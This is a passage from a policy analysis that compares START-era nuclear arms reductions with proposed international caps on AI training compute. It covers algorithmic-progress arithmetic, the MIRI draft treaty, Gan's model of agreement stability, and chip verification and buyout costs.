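Ukraine's missiles were also eliminated for reasons other than decay. A political bargain set the date for removing the warheads, and START I's rule on empty silos gave Ukraine a reason to destroy the launchers. Bleek reports in *U.S., Russia Complete START I Reductions* that Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan all met their obligations well before the deadline. That overstates Ukraine's progress, since in July 2001 it still had 13 silos that counted as 130 warheads.

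START I helped cause the cuts, but it had more influence on which weapons were cut, and by when, than on the overall decline.

### START II and SORT

START II is the nearest thing to a control case, because the two governments agreed on its terms but never applied them. Russia's totals kept falling without it, by 1,621 accountable warheads (29 percent) and 327 delivery vehicles between December 2001 and July 2009. No deadline required these cuts, since Russia was already under START I's ceiling and SORT's ceiling did not apply until the end of 2012. The codification thesis fits this period better than any other.

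Lack of money shrank Russia's arsenal without any help from a treaty, but it did not make Russia give up land-based missiles with MIRVs, the kind Washington feared most. If anything, it made MIRVs more attractive. START II would have banned these missiles, and in 2009 Russia still had 224 of them. By early 2011 the number was below 150, according to the Congressional Research Service, but Russia was by then deploying a new type that carried several warheads.

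SORT did little more than codify the warhead levels both presidents had announced before negotiations began. It might have kept a later American president from adding warheads, but none tried, so it probably caused no cuts.

### New START

When New START took effect in February 2011, Russia already met two of the three limits it had seven years to reach. It had 1,537 warheads against a limit of 1,550, and 521 deployed delivery vehicles against a limit of 700, so it could have deployed 179 more delivery vehicles. It exceeded only the third limit, with 865 deployed and non-deployed launchers and bombers against 800. In *New START Aggregate Numbers Released*, Kristensen thought the excess was mainly retired ICBMs, and wrote that the figures made one wonder what the delay over ratification had been about.

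His joke was fair in 2011 but out of date within a few years. As new Russian missiles arrived, Russia's total rose to 1,643 in September 2014, 93 above the coming limit, according to the U.S. State Department's *New START Treaty Aggregate Numbers of Strategic Offensive Arms* (2015). By February 2018 it had fallen by 199. Russia may have been planning to retire the older missiles anyway, so the whole drop can't be credited to the treaty. But Russia now had to manage its forces to meet a limit that had required no cuts when the treaty was signed.

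The figure for September 2022 supports the same conclusion. Russia declared 1,549 warheads, one below the legal limit, according to the state news agency TASS. A force governed only by age and budgets could reach that number by chance, but careful planning is a likelier explanation.

New START required more of the United States, which removed 230 deployed delivery vehicles by February 2018 while Russia added six. Much of what the United States cut had little military value. Kristensen calculated that the 882 deployed vehicles it declared in 2011 included 144 bombers, only about 60 of which had nuclear missions. The rest counted because they still carried some of the equipment for those missions. The combined total of deployed and non-deployed launchers also included about 100 silos that were already empty.

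Besides these easy cuts, the United States made a smaller real one. In 2011 it had 450 ICBMs and 288 submarine missiles deployed, and the Pentagon's plan for 2018 allowed 400 and 240. That meant taking 98 working missiles out of service. New START's limits of 700 and 800 are the obvious cause. Age was not the reason, since the Air Force expected the Minuteman III to last until 2030, and the senators who fought to keep every silo did not think the missiles lacked targets.

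Both sides could also easily have deployed more warheads, since each had hundreds in storage and missiles with room for them. The Arms Control Association noted in 2021 that each country's total had stayed roughly between 1,300 and 1,450 since the limits took effect. In 2022 the United States reached 1,515 and Russia 1,549, but neither declared a total above New START's limit of 1,550. Perhaps neither wanted more, though that is hard to believe of Russia, whose 2022 total was one warhead below the limit.

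New START therefore recorded a Russian decline that had already happened and forced a modest American one. Its largest effect was probably to stop both sides from increasing their forces again.

### The test since February 2026

The end of the ceiling should make little difference if the codification thesis is right, but the forces should now grow if the ceiling was holding them down.

Both countries have the means to deploy more warheads. The Federation of American Scientists estimated in February 2026 that the United States could raise its ICBM warheads from 400 to at most 800 and realistically add another 400 to 500 on submarines. Russia could add about 400 on ICBMs and 200 to 300 on submarines. Added to its 2022 figure, that would give Russia 2,149 to 2,249 warheads, not counting any extra bomber weapons.

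Plans for an increase are less definite. Pranay Vaddi, President Biden's arms control adviser, said in June 2024 that the United States might need more deployed warheads in the coming years, but the nuclear guidance Biden approved that year did not order an increase. In 2025 Congress provided $62 million for work on the disabled Trident tubes, to begin after 1 March 2026. In February 2026 Russia promised to stay within the old limits for as long as the United States did.

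This is a weak test for several reasons. The first is that expanding a force takes a long time. The Federation of American Scientists expects that adding warheads across the American submarine fleet would take many months, and that reloading 50 empty silos would take several years. If a force hasn't grown by the end of 2026, there may not have been enough time.

New START also partly shaped the forces themselves, because both governments designed their new missiles, submarines and bombers on the assumption that neither would exceed its levels. If deployed warheads stay near 1,550 for a decade, that may be because factories were building weapons planned around the treaty when it expired.

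An increase would be hard to interpret too. The United States might now want more warheads because of China's growing arsenal, even if Russia added none. A Russian increase would be more informative, particularly if it came first and used missiles Russia already had. But without data exchanges or inspections, outsiders might struggle to detect it.

The three years before the expiry may be more informative. From February 2023 nobody could inspect whether Russia was keeping to the limit, and it had room for 600 or 700 more warheads. American intelligence found no large breach, only a possible small one in 2024. Russia either took the limit seriously without inspections or saw little use for more warheads. The first explanation is slightly more likely, because Russia's last declared count was 1,549, just under the limit of 1,550.

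### What made the cuts negotiable

If some of the cuts were real concessions, something must have made it possible to trade them. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that the main obstacle to arms control is inspection. Inspectors must see enough to catch cheating, but whatever else they see may help their own side win a war. For example, a visit to check that a base has no banned missiles also shows how to attack the base. If inspections thorough enough to catch cheating would reveal too much, no deal is possible, even if both sides would gain from one.

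Their model has one state that might arm in secret and another that watches it. In simplified form, leaving out the discount for future gains, a deal holds if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k.

Here λ is the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects it before then. S is what the cheater would lose if the deal collapsed, G is what the new weapons would be worth, and k is the cost of building them. The bracket on the left is the chance that the cheating is exposed, either because the weapons appear or because the other side finds the programme.

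Suppose λ is 0.1, S is 10, G is 40 and k is 1. The right side is 0.1 × 40 − 1 = 3. With a 10 percent chance of detection, the left side is 0.19 × 10 = 1.9, so cheating is worthwhile. With a 50 percent chance, it is 0.55 × 10 = 5.5, and the deal holds. The break-even point is a detection chance of about 22 percent. If satellites and spies can provide that, the two states don't need inspectors. Otherwise, the watched state has to admit inspectors and consider what else they will learn.

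Coe and Vaynman find that most Cold War agreements covered only weapons that each side could monitor on its own, and that the sides agreed to inspections where these would reveal little. The START treaties fit this pattern well. Silos were already visible from space, so an inspector who counted the covered warheads on one missile learned little that would help destroy it. Counting stored warheads would have revealed more, and no START treaty allowed it. The theory explains what the treaties covered better than it explains when the two sides signed them, since silos were as visible in 1982, when the talks began, as in 1991, when they produced START I.

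Better political relations could account for the timing of the cuts. When the START I cuts were complete, Secretary of State Colin Powell said in *On the Achievement of the Final Reductions under the START Treaty* (2001) that the United States and Russia "are no longer adversaries". But friendlier relations did not lead to stricter treaties, since SORT, the loosest of them, dates from the months after Powell's statement. A treaty could also keep working for a while after relations worsened. *U.S., Russia Adhering to New Start Despite War* (Bugos, 2022) reports that the two countries exchanged their New START data a few days after Russia invaded Ukraine. Russia stopped sharing data a year later. Goodwill seems to matter more for starting a treaty than for keeping one going from month to month.

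Or perhaps the cuts were negotiable because both sides had far more weapons than they needed. This differs from the codification thesis because a surplus weapon may be in perfect condition. Bleek cites estimates that in late 2001 the United States had more than 5,000 warheads in reserve and Russia more than 13,000, counting shorter-range ones. Governments with reserves that size could give up deployed warheads at little risk. A shrinking surplus would also help explain why the cuts got smaller as the ceilings fell. But surplus is a poor explanation for the SS-18 cuts, because Moscow fought to keep those missiles.

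Predictability is a reason to sign even a treaty that requires no cuts. According to the Congressional Research Service, General John Hyten, who commanded American nuclear forces, told Congress in 2019 that New START's limits made the future size of Russia's force predictable. His support carries some weight, since the treaty limited his own weapons too. The Arms Control Association's *START I at a Glance* goes too far when it calls START I indispensable to the deep reductions because of the predictability it brought, since Russia's numbers fell a long way after 2001 with no deadline to meet. But Russia insisted that SORT be binding largely to hold later American presidents to Bush's number. The United States got a similar benefit from New START once new missiles gave Russia the chance to expand its force.

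## Why a compute cap would have to fall over time

New START's limit of 1,550 warheads stayed about equally strict for the eight years it applied, because a warhead in 2026 could do roughly what a warhead could do in 2018. Under a fixed compute cap, developers could build more capable AI every year as algorithms improved, so the cap would have to fall just to keep AI capability where it was.

### The arithmetic

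Suppose that better algorithms divide the computation needed for a given capability by a factor g each year. After t years, a training run of C FLOP achieves what would have taken

C × gᵗ

FLOP at the start. This is the run's effective compute. To hold effective compute at C, the parties would have to lower the cap to

C ÷ gᵗ.

With a fixed cap of 10²⁵ FLOP and g = 3, a developer could legally reach an effective compute of 2.2 × 10²⁸ after seven years, about 2,200 times the original limit. The table shows how far the cap would have to fall by START I's deadlines of three, five and seven years to prevent this.

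| Years | Cap if g = 3 (FLOP) | Cap if g = 6 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²³ | 4.6 × 10²² |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²² | 1.3 × 10²¹ |
| 7 | 4.6 × 10²¹ | 3.6 × 10¹⁹ |

Even the slower of these two schedules cuts the cap by more than 99.9 percent, whereas START I required the United States to cut its accountable warheads by 43 percent in seven years.

The later caps are very low in practice. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that 16 Nvidia H100s, which are widely used AI chips, could perform 10²² FLOP of training in 7.3 days. At that speed, they would reach the seven-year cap for g = 3 in less than four days, and a single H100 would reach the seven-year cap for g = 6 in about ten hours.

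Inspectors would struggle to detect the hardware well before then. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) find that satellites can reliably spot a data centre with about 10,000 H100s, mainly by its cooling equipment. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like that of a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. Those 100 chips could exceed the three-year cap for g = 3 in about six weeks.

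The formula assumes that a better algorithm saves the same share of computation at every scale, but some methods may help only very large runs. It also leaves out what a model can gain after training by computing for longer before it answers, which a cap on training doesn't limit.

### How fast do algorithms improve?

Scher and colleagues use a factor of three a year, from a 2024 study of language models by Anson Ho and colleagues. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) cites the same study in arguing that fixed thresholds go out of date. Ho and colleagues' study appeared before OpenAI released its first "reasoning" model, so it can't show whether progress has sped up since. The g = 6 column shows the effect of doubling that factor.

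Progress can also jump well ahead of its average rate. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own, equal to nearly two years of average progress. Another jump could come with little warning, and AI systems that do AI research might raise the average rate.

Errors in g compound. If negotiators write a seven-year schedule for g = 3 and the true figure is 6, the final cap allows

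(6 ÷ 3)⁷ = 128

times the effective compute they intended. If they make the opposite mistake, the cap is 128 times stricter than it needs to be and bans a great deal of harmless work. START I's negotiators could write their last number seven years ahead because they knew what a warhead would be in 2001. Nobody can do this for FLOP with much confidence, so a compute treaty needs some way to revise its cap.

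### Where proposals put the cap

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, four of which set thresholds. Besides the two already mentioned, these are *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human*, by Anthony Aguirre.

| Proposal | Training prohibited above | Licence or monitoring above |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | – |
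| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP |

Al Ramiah and colleagues give 10²⁵ as an example of a ceiling that triggers closer scrutiny, which is less strict than the table suggests. The strictest and loosest prohibitions differ by a factor of 1,000, or a little over six years of progress at g = 3. An unrevised cap of 10²⁴ would therefore permit in six years roughly what a cap of 10²⁷ permits now.

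Miotti and Aguirre would also limit a computing cluster's speed, to 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ FLOP per second respectively. A cluster would need more than three years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP at Miotti's limit and about four months at Aguirre's. A speed limit gives inspectors time to notice a violation, but like a cap, it becomes less restrictive as algorithms improve.

Proposed thresholds have not always fallen over time. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed a threshold of 10²¹ FLOP in 2023. The later *A Narrow Path* sets its licensing threshold 10,000 times higher. The two rules are not identical, but the increase may reflect political pressure. As ordinary models get bigger, a low threshold covers more companies and products, which gives more people a reason to oppose it.

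### Who would revise it, and how often

Under most of the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed, thresholds would need regular revision. Miotti and Wasil wanted the parties to meet in Geneva at least once a year. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who study compute thresholds, suggested revising them "every couple of months". At g = 3, the effective compute that an unchanged cap allows triples between yearly meetings but grows by only about 20 percent in two months.

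Legislators have already delegated this kind of decision. The EU's AI Act sets a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for the models it regulates most closely, and the European Commission can change the number without a full vote of the European Parliament. Crossing that threshold triggers extra duties but does not prohibit anything. Governments would probably be slower to delegate a decision that could shut down their own companies' projects.

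Al Ramiah and colleagues would have an expert panel set the new cap with the help of capability tests. When a model matched an earlier one's scores with less computation, the panel would lower the cap. This ties the cap to measured progress instead of a forecast, but the panel can only react after someone has trained the more efficient model. Al Ramiah and colleagues want a substantial safety margin because the tests are imprecise, and this delay is another reason to have one.

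### The MIRI draft agreement

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit whose researchers think that superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would probably kill everyone. Their draft treaty is the most detailed of these proposals. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards such systems, possibly for decades.

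The draft treaty prohibits any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who check that it uses only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs need no approval. Models that exist before the treaty takes effect can be trained further with at most 10²³ FLOP. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s must be in a declared and monitored facility. Large data centres can stay where they are, but owners of smaller groups above this limit may have to move their chips to such a facility.

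The MIRI cap of 10²⁴ FLOP is deliberately below what developers were already using. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴. The draft's commentary correctly cites START I as a precedent for limits below current levels, since it made each side phase out more than 4,000 warheads. It also cites the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made navies scrap warships. But neither treaty is a precedent for a limit that must keep falling to have the same effect. At g = 3, a run at the cap would match DeepSeek-V3 after one year and a present-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP after a little over four years.

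The draft deals with this partly through its rules for changing the thresholds. A Coalition Technical Body, led by a Director-General, can propose new ones. If waiting would pose a security risk, the Director-General can change a threshold at once, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. The council's first members would be the United States and China, each with a veto.

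This gives the technical body far more power than New START's commission, the BCC, which could not change the ceiling at all. It is still a weak way to lower a cap repeatedly. If either country refuses a lower cap, the old, higher one returns after thirty days, and leaving the number unchanged loosens the limit over time. At g = 3, the cap would have to fall by about 9 percent a month just to stay equally strict. Article III, which contains the emergency power, doesn't say whether the Director-General could reissue the same change on the thirty-first day. If reissuing isn't allowed, either country could let the limit loosen by withholding its approval.

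The veto may also be needed to get both governments to sign, since neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to let an international official decide indefinitely what its companies may train. A thirty-day change at least gives the two governments time to look at the evidence while the lower cap applies.

### Stopping the algorithms instead

MIRI would address algorithmic progress mainly by banning the research behind it. Article VIII restricts work that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also restricts research on training methods that could run outside monitored facilities, and the design of more efficient AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal.

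If the ban worked perfectly, g would be 1 and the cap could stay where it was. A partial success would still help a great deal. If the ban reduced g from 3 to 1.5, a cap that started at 10²⁵ would have to fall to

10²⁵ ÷ 1.5⁷ = 5.9 × 10²³

after seven years, instead of 4.6 × 10²¹. That is about 130 times more computation for legal uses, and a violator would need a much larger and more visible cluster.

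Scher and colleagues think the ban is enforceable partly because the field is small. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Governments could interview them, track where they work and protect whistleblowers. The monitored runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would also show whether algorithms were still improving despite the ban.

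But research is much harder to count than chips. A few people with ordinary computers might develop a new approach, as the draft's commentary concedes, and runs below 10²² FLOP leave room to test ideas without approval. The ban would also restrict what scientists may publish and teach, which many people would oppose even if they supported a cap. It would probably slow progress without stopping it, so the parties would still need to lower the cap from time to time. Without a ban of this kind, though, the table's later caps would be too low to enforce, so Scher and colleagues are right that a cap on computation can't work alone for long.

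### Gan's agreement clock

Even if algorithms stopped improving, a growing stock of chips could undermine an agreement. *Agreements Have a Clock*, a 2026 paper by Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models two countries that pause AI development while continuing to install chips. The later a country secretly restarts, the more computing power it has, so it advances faster and leaves its rival less time to respond.

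One of Gan's examples is Plan A, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. As Gan summarises it, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, pause AI development at the level of top human experts in 2035 and restart it in 2040. During the pause, each side declares its computing power, and training takes place only in audited clusters.

In Gan's main example, one country is six months behind the other. If the leader stopped, the follower would take 12 months to catch up, because it initially gets 81 percent of its progress from the leader's ideas and has less left to copy as the gap closes. Computing power doubles every six months, but quadrupling it only doubles the pace of research, so research capacity doubles every year.

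Each country then weighs cheating against complying. Compliance is worth 2.5 to it, an undetected breakout 3.2 and an open race 1.0. If the rival catches a cheat in time, it restarts its own programme and the two countries race. Cheating therefore doesn't pay if the chance p of being caught in time satisfies

3.2 × (1 − p) + 1.0 × p ≤ 2.5,

which means that p must be at least 32 percent. As the time to respond shrinks, inspectors have to work harder to keep p that high. But each country gains only 1.5 from cooperating instead of racing, and it won't spend more than that on monitoring. At the costs Gan assumes, this allows at most 0.0556 expected findings a month if a country is cheating.

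| Months into the pause | Months to catch up | Findings a month needed to deter cheating | Can the agreement hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | No |

The two limits meet after 18.9 months, when the follower needs 6.89 months to catch up. After that, monitoring good enough to deter cheating is a greater burden than the agreement is worth to either side. The gap in capability has not changed, so a government that watched only the rival's best models would miss the danger. Plan A's pause would last 60 months, more than three times the 18.9 months.

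The figure of 18.9 months is not a forecast. Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs for illustration, and took the six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project's own judgements. Changing the inputs moves the date a long way:

- If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement can hold for 31.8 months. If it costs twice as much, the agreement can't start.
- If computing power doubles every three months instead of six, the limit is 10.9 months.
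- If a country needs two months to restart its programme after catching a cheat, the limit is also 10.9 months.
- If both countries commit to the same safety research and verify it, the limit rises to 25.5 months.
- If the follower has as much computing power as the leader but is still six months behind, it can catch up in 4.4 months, and the agreement can't start at the assumed monitoring cost.

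The model also makes the strong assumption that a temporary lead is valuable in itself, perhaps because a country could use it for military or political advantage. In the main example, the breakout's value of 3.2 depends on this assumption, because the follower overtakes the paused leader but the leader still finishes first after it restarts. Deterrence also doesn't guarantee safety, since a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68 percent of the time at the minimum level of monitoring.

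The mechanism is more convincing than the date because it requires only that chips accumulate during the pause and that more chips speed up a secret programme. A falling cap on training runs would not remove this danger, because a country could obey the cap while building up the hardware to break it. In Gan's model, the countdown to that date would stop if the two countries also froze their computing power. The MIRI draft lets its Executive Council limit yearly chip production to prevent a rapid breakout, but the limit is optional, and the United States and China would both have to agree to it.

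## What START's methods offer a falling compute cap

Scher and colleagues model several of their rules on START I, including the requirement that each side declare what it holds and where, but they do not copy its schedule of falling ceilings. No START treaty limited anything like computation. We can therefore only infer what START's methods would do for a falling compute cap, and the calculations below are illustrations.

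### Chips held and computation used

A treaty could cap the number of AI chips each country holds or the FLOP in any one training run. Of the two, chips are more like missiles, because an owner can declare them, an inspector can count them, and a country over the ceiling has to give some up.

A cap on training runs limits an activity, so nobody has to destroy anything to comply. The closest nuclear parallel is the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which Scher and colleagues also cite. It limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons and set no schedule for lowering that limit.

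Another difference between the two caps is that countries scrap missiles to meet a deadline, but the models that developers trained under an old training cap still exist after the cap falls.

### START I's schedule applied to compute

START I's warhead ceiling fell from 9,150 to 6,000 in the four years between its first and last deadlines. That is a fall of

1 − (6,000 ÷ 9,150)^(1/4) = 10 percent a year.

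With threefold algorithmic progress each year, a training cap has to fall by

1 − 1/3 = 67 percent a year

to hold capability where it was. The table tries both approaches on a cap that starts at 10²⁵ FLOP. In the third column, the cap falls in the same proportions as START I's ceilings did from the 10,563 warheads the United States had in 1990.

| Months after entry into force | START I warhead ceiling | Cap cut in START I's proportions (FLOP) | Effective compute that cap allows | Cap cut by 67 percent a year (FLOP) | Effective compute allowed just before that cut |
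|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ | – |
| 36 | 9,150 | 8.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.3 × 10²⁶ | 3.7 × 10²³ | 2.7 × 10²⁶ |
| 60 | 7,950 | 7.5 × 10²⁴ | 1.8 × 10²⁷ | 4.1 × 10²² | 9 × 10²⁵ |
| 84 | 6,000 | 5.7 × 10²⁴ | 1.2 × 10²⁸ | 4.6 × 10²¹ | 9 × 10²⁵ |

Cutting a compute cap by the same proportions as START I would hardly help. After seven years, the cap would still allow about 1,240 times the original effective compute, compared with 2,187 times if it never fell.

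The steeper schedule restores the original limit at each deadline, but the limit loosens between deadlines. On the last day of the first interval, a developer could legally train a model with 27 times the effective compute the treaty was meant to allow, and could keep that model afterwards. START I's long first interval carried less risk, because a slow start only meant each side kept its old weapons longer.

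The negotiators could set each ceiling low enough for the end of its interval. The cap would then start at 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP, about an eighth of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3. Developers would face the largest cut on the first day, whereas START I left more than 40 percent of each side's warhead cut to the last two years. The cap could instead fall in smaller steps, but it would have to fall about once a month to keep the limit from loosening by more than 10 percent between steps.

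Either way, the negotiators would have to guess the rate of progress. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. At 60-fold, the cap after seven years would be 3.6 × 10¹² FLOP, which one H100 chip could perform in less than a hundredth of a second. No treaty could enforce a cap that low, and the absurd result is a good reason not to extrapolate any such rate for seven years.

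The cap probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress enough to make the guess easier. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) catalogued past innovations and calculated how many of them researchers could have developed under caps of different sizes. It concluded that compute caps alone were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

### A single deadline and freedom to mix

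New START had one deadline, seven years after it took effect. A training cap on the same schedule would loosen for seven years before its first cut.

A single deadline suits a task that countries do once, such as moving chips into monitored facilities. Scher and colleagues allow 120 days for this. They also consider staged deadlines, with ten days for data centres of more than 100,000 H100-equivalents and another 30 days for those above 10,000. Staging would let inspectors start with the sites that are easiest to find, but it would also give governments longer to hide the smaller ones. That risk was smaller for START I's silos because silos can't be moved.

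Freedom to mix, which lets each side divide an overall limit as it chooses, is more dangerous for compute than it was for missiles. Suppose a treaty allowed each country 10²⁶ FLOP of training a year. A country could do 100 runs of 10²⁴ FLOP or a single run of 10²⁶. New START had a similar gap, since it let a side put all its warheads on heavy ICBMs, but neither side wanted to. AI developers do want very large runs, so a compute treaty would need sublimits on run size.

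A cap on each run is one such sublimit. The MIRI draft also limits further training of existing models to 10²³ FLOP. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model, typically takes less than 1 percent of the computation used in the original training. For a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, 1 percent is 10²³ FLOP, so that limit would leave most fine-tuning legal.

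The same paper adds that developers can train a small model to imitate a larger one. The small model's gain in capability doesn't appear in the compute count, just as New START's bomber rule left some weapons out of the warhead count.

### Destroying chips, or paying for them

Rules on destruction matter only for a cap on chips. The MIRI draft resembles START I in that a broken or surplus chip still counts as a working one until officials certify its destruction. Chips should be easier to destroy under inspection than warheads, because an inspector can watch a commercial chip being crushed without learning anything about weapon design. There is therefore less reason to leave surplus chips in storage.

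Owners would probably prefer to disable chips. With the algorithms of 2025, training requires chips to exchange data much faster than running a finished model does. Scher and colleagues point out that slow network cables could therefore leave a data centre able to run models but not to train them. The owner would keep something useful, as with weapons uranium diluted into reactor fuel, but a technical crew could replace the cables, whereas reversing the dilution takes an enrichment plant. That makes the method more like the disabled Trident tubes, which Russia could check only while New START's inspections continued.

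Paying owners to scrap their chips would cost far more than dismantling Soviet missiles did. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, or $31,000 each, and Koopmanschap and Barten put the world's stock of frontier AI chips at 20.2 million. If governments bought out 43 percent of these, the share of its accountable warheads that START I required the United States to cut, they would pay

0.43 × 20.2 million × $31,000 = $270 billion.

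This figure is rough, since chips differ and lose value with age, but it is about 40 times the $6.4 billion that Congress had authorised for Cooperative Threat Reduction by 2003.

The politics would also differ. The United States paid much poorer countries to destroy weapons they could hardly afford to keep. Under a treaty with China, each government would mostly be compensating its own companies. Scher and colleagues suggest the United States could do this under its constitutional rules on taking private property. START offers no example of a government buying out a profitable industry.

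### Three ways to lower the number

START I is the best evidence for setting a schedule in advance. Both sides met its last deadline without a new vote, and the United States cut its total by more than 1,000 accountable warheads in the final five months. But the negotiators knew what a warhead's military value would be in seven years. The two governments later revised only one START schedule, START II's, and they moved its deadlines back.

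Negotiating a new treaty for each step would be far too slow, though it would let negotiators use recent evidence. New START was quick for a treaty of its kind but still took 22 months from the presidents' instructions to entry into force. If progress is threefold a year, effective compute under an unchanged cap would grow more than sevenfold in that time. Nearly eight years passed between the signing of SORT and of New START, and over that period effective compute would grow more than 5,000-fold. In the 16 years since New START was signed, the two governments have not agreed on another step.

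An end date with one extension has the same problem. If a training cap were extended unchanged for five years, as New START was, effective compute could grow 243-fold over that time even if everyone complied.

The MIRI draft has no end date. A country that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice and either hand over its larger chip clusters or permanently disable them. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this goes beyond past withdrawal clauses. A government that has decided to leave in order to build more powerful AI seems unlikely to give up its chips first.

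The remaining option is to let a standing body lower the cap. START has no example of this, but New START's commission, the BCC, shows that such a body can keep technical rules up to date, and a compute treaty would need many such rules. For instance, chips can calculate at different levels of precision, so the parties need a rule for counting FLOP. The MIRI draft uses either the actual number of operations or the equivalent number at a standard precision, whichever is higher. Its technical body could also test newly trained models to see whether the cap needed to change, much as Al Ramiah and colleagues propose.

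The veto is still the weak point, since either government can loosen the cap by blocking every change. Requiring consensus would protect a warhead ceiling from pressure to relax it, but it doesn't give a compute cap the protection that the draft's commentary claims.

The parties could reverse the default, so that the cap fell automatically every month unless both governments agreed to slow it. They would use the technical body's tests to decide when to consider slowing it. They would consent to the reductions once, as in START I, and a veto by either government would then keep the cap falling. If progress slowed, one government could refuse to slow the reductions and keep harmless work illegal, which might drive the other out of the treaty. This method still looks better than the three simpler ones, but no START treaty tested it.

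### Old missiles and new chips

The analogy's most serious weakness is that Washington and Moscow were cutting ageing forces that were larger than they needed, while companies are still adding AI chips and earning money from them.

Scher and colleagues estimate that chips last only a few years, which suggests that a treaty could shrink the stock by stopping replacements. The decline would start slowly if the stock had been growing quickly, because most of the chips would be new. Suppose that chips last five years and that installed computing power has been doubling every six months, the rate Gan assumes for a pause. Three-quarters of that power would be in chips less than a year old. If production stopped, 94 percent of the total would still be working after 36 months, START I's first deadline, and 75 percent after four years. That remaining 75 percent would fail during the fifth year.

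Lowering the cap on chips would therefore mean scrapping equipment that owners still wanted. START offers only small precedents, about 50 Russian SS-18s under START I and 98 American missiles under New START.

A cap on training runs would be less of a burden on owners, who could still earn money by running existing models. The danger, as in Gan's model, is that the stock of chips keeps growing. New START dealt with a similar risk by limiting spare launchers as well as deployed ones. A treaty could similarly combine a falling cap on training runs with a fixed ceiling on all chips, at about the level already installed. Companies would have to give up growth, but they could keep the data centres they had paid for.

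Lowering a compute cap also makes verification harder, because smaller data centres become able to break it. START did not have this problem, since each side had fewer weapons to inspect as the ceilings fell. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide that draw more than 10 megawatts, roughly the power 10,000 H100s need. Between 10,000 and 30,000 draw more than 0.1 megawatts. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that monitoring must either expand over time or cover a large amount of computation from the start.

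The second option is closer to START I, which began with a full declaration and baseline inspections. It also fits Koopmanschap and Barten's finding that inspectors could keep tracking new chips even under a low cap, because few companies can make them. Inspectors would then need to find hidden chips only once, when the treaty began.

That first search would have to be thorough. Koopmanschap and Barten think on the order of a million chips may be unaccounted for, about 5 percent of the total. In START I's early years, a hidden 5 percent would hardly have mattered. But if one government had secretly gathered a tenth of those chips, and they were as fast as H100s, it could use them to exceed the MIRI draft's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in about three hours.

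### The category-error objection

Some critics reject the whole approach. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, a paper from the National Institute for Public Policy, call it a "category error" to treat AI as a class of weapons that governments can count and cap. The same model can write a legal brief in the morning and a phishing campaign at noon, with no change that an inspector could see. What matters, they argue, is computing time, model weights, engineers and electricity, none of which suits inspections or ceilings. They also expect China to cheat while American courts hold American companies to the rules. They want the United States to deny China chips, chipmaking tools and expertise instead. (A note at the end discloses that an AI model, Claude 4.7, largely wrote the section with the category-error argument, which the authors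 then edited.)

A count of chips or FLOP doesn't show what a model is for. START had a similar problem with bombers, the most versatile weapons it covered. The negotiators never found a good way to count aircraft that could carry either nuclear or conventional weapons, and the dispute over converted B-52Hs was still unresolved when New START expired.

But a cap on training would limit how capable new models become, whatever their use, so inspectors would not have to determine whether a model was writing legal briefs or phishing emails. Dodge and Hochberg's policy also depends on controlling chips, including "the chips already in the wild". If governments can find those chips well enough to deny them to China, they can probably count many of them for a treaty. Denial has the advantage of not needing China's consent, but Dodge and Hochberg admit that it is incomplete. They cite a Reuters review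 that found at least 11 Chinese entities seeking restricted chips through cloud services.

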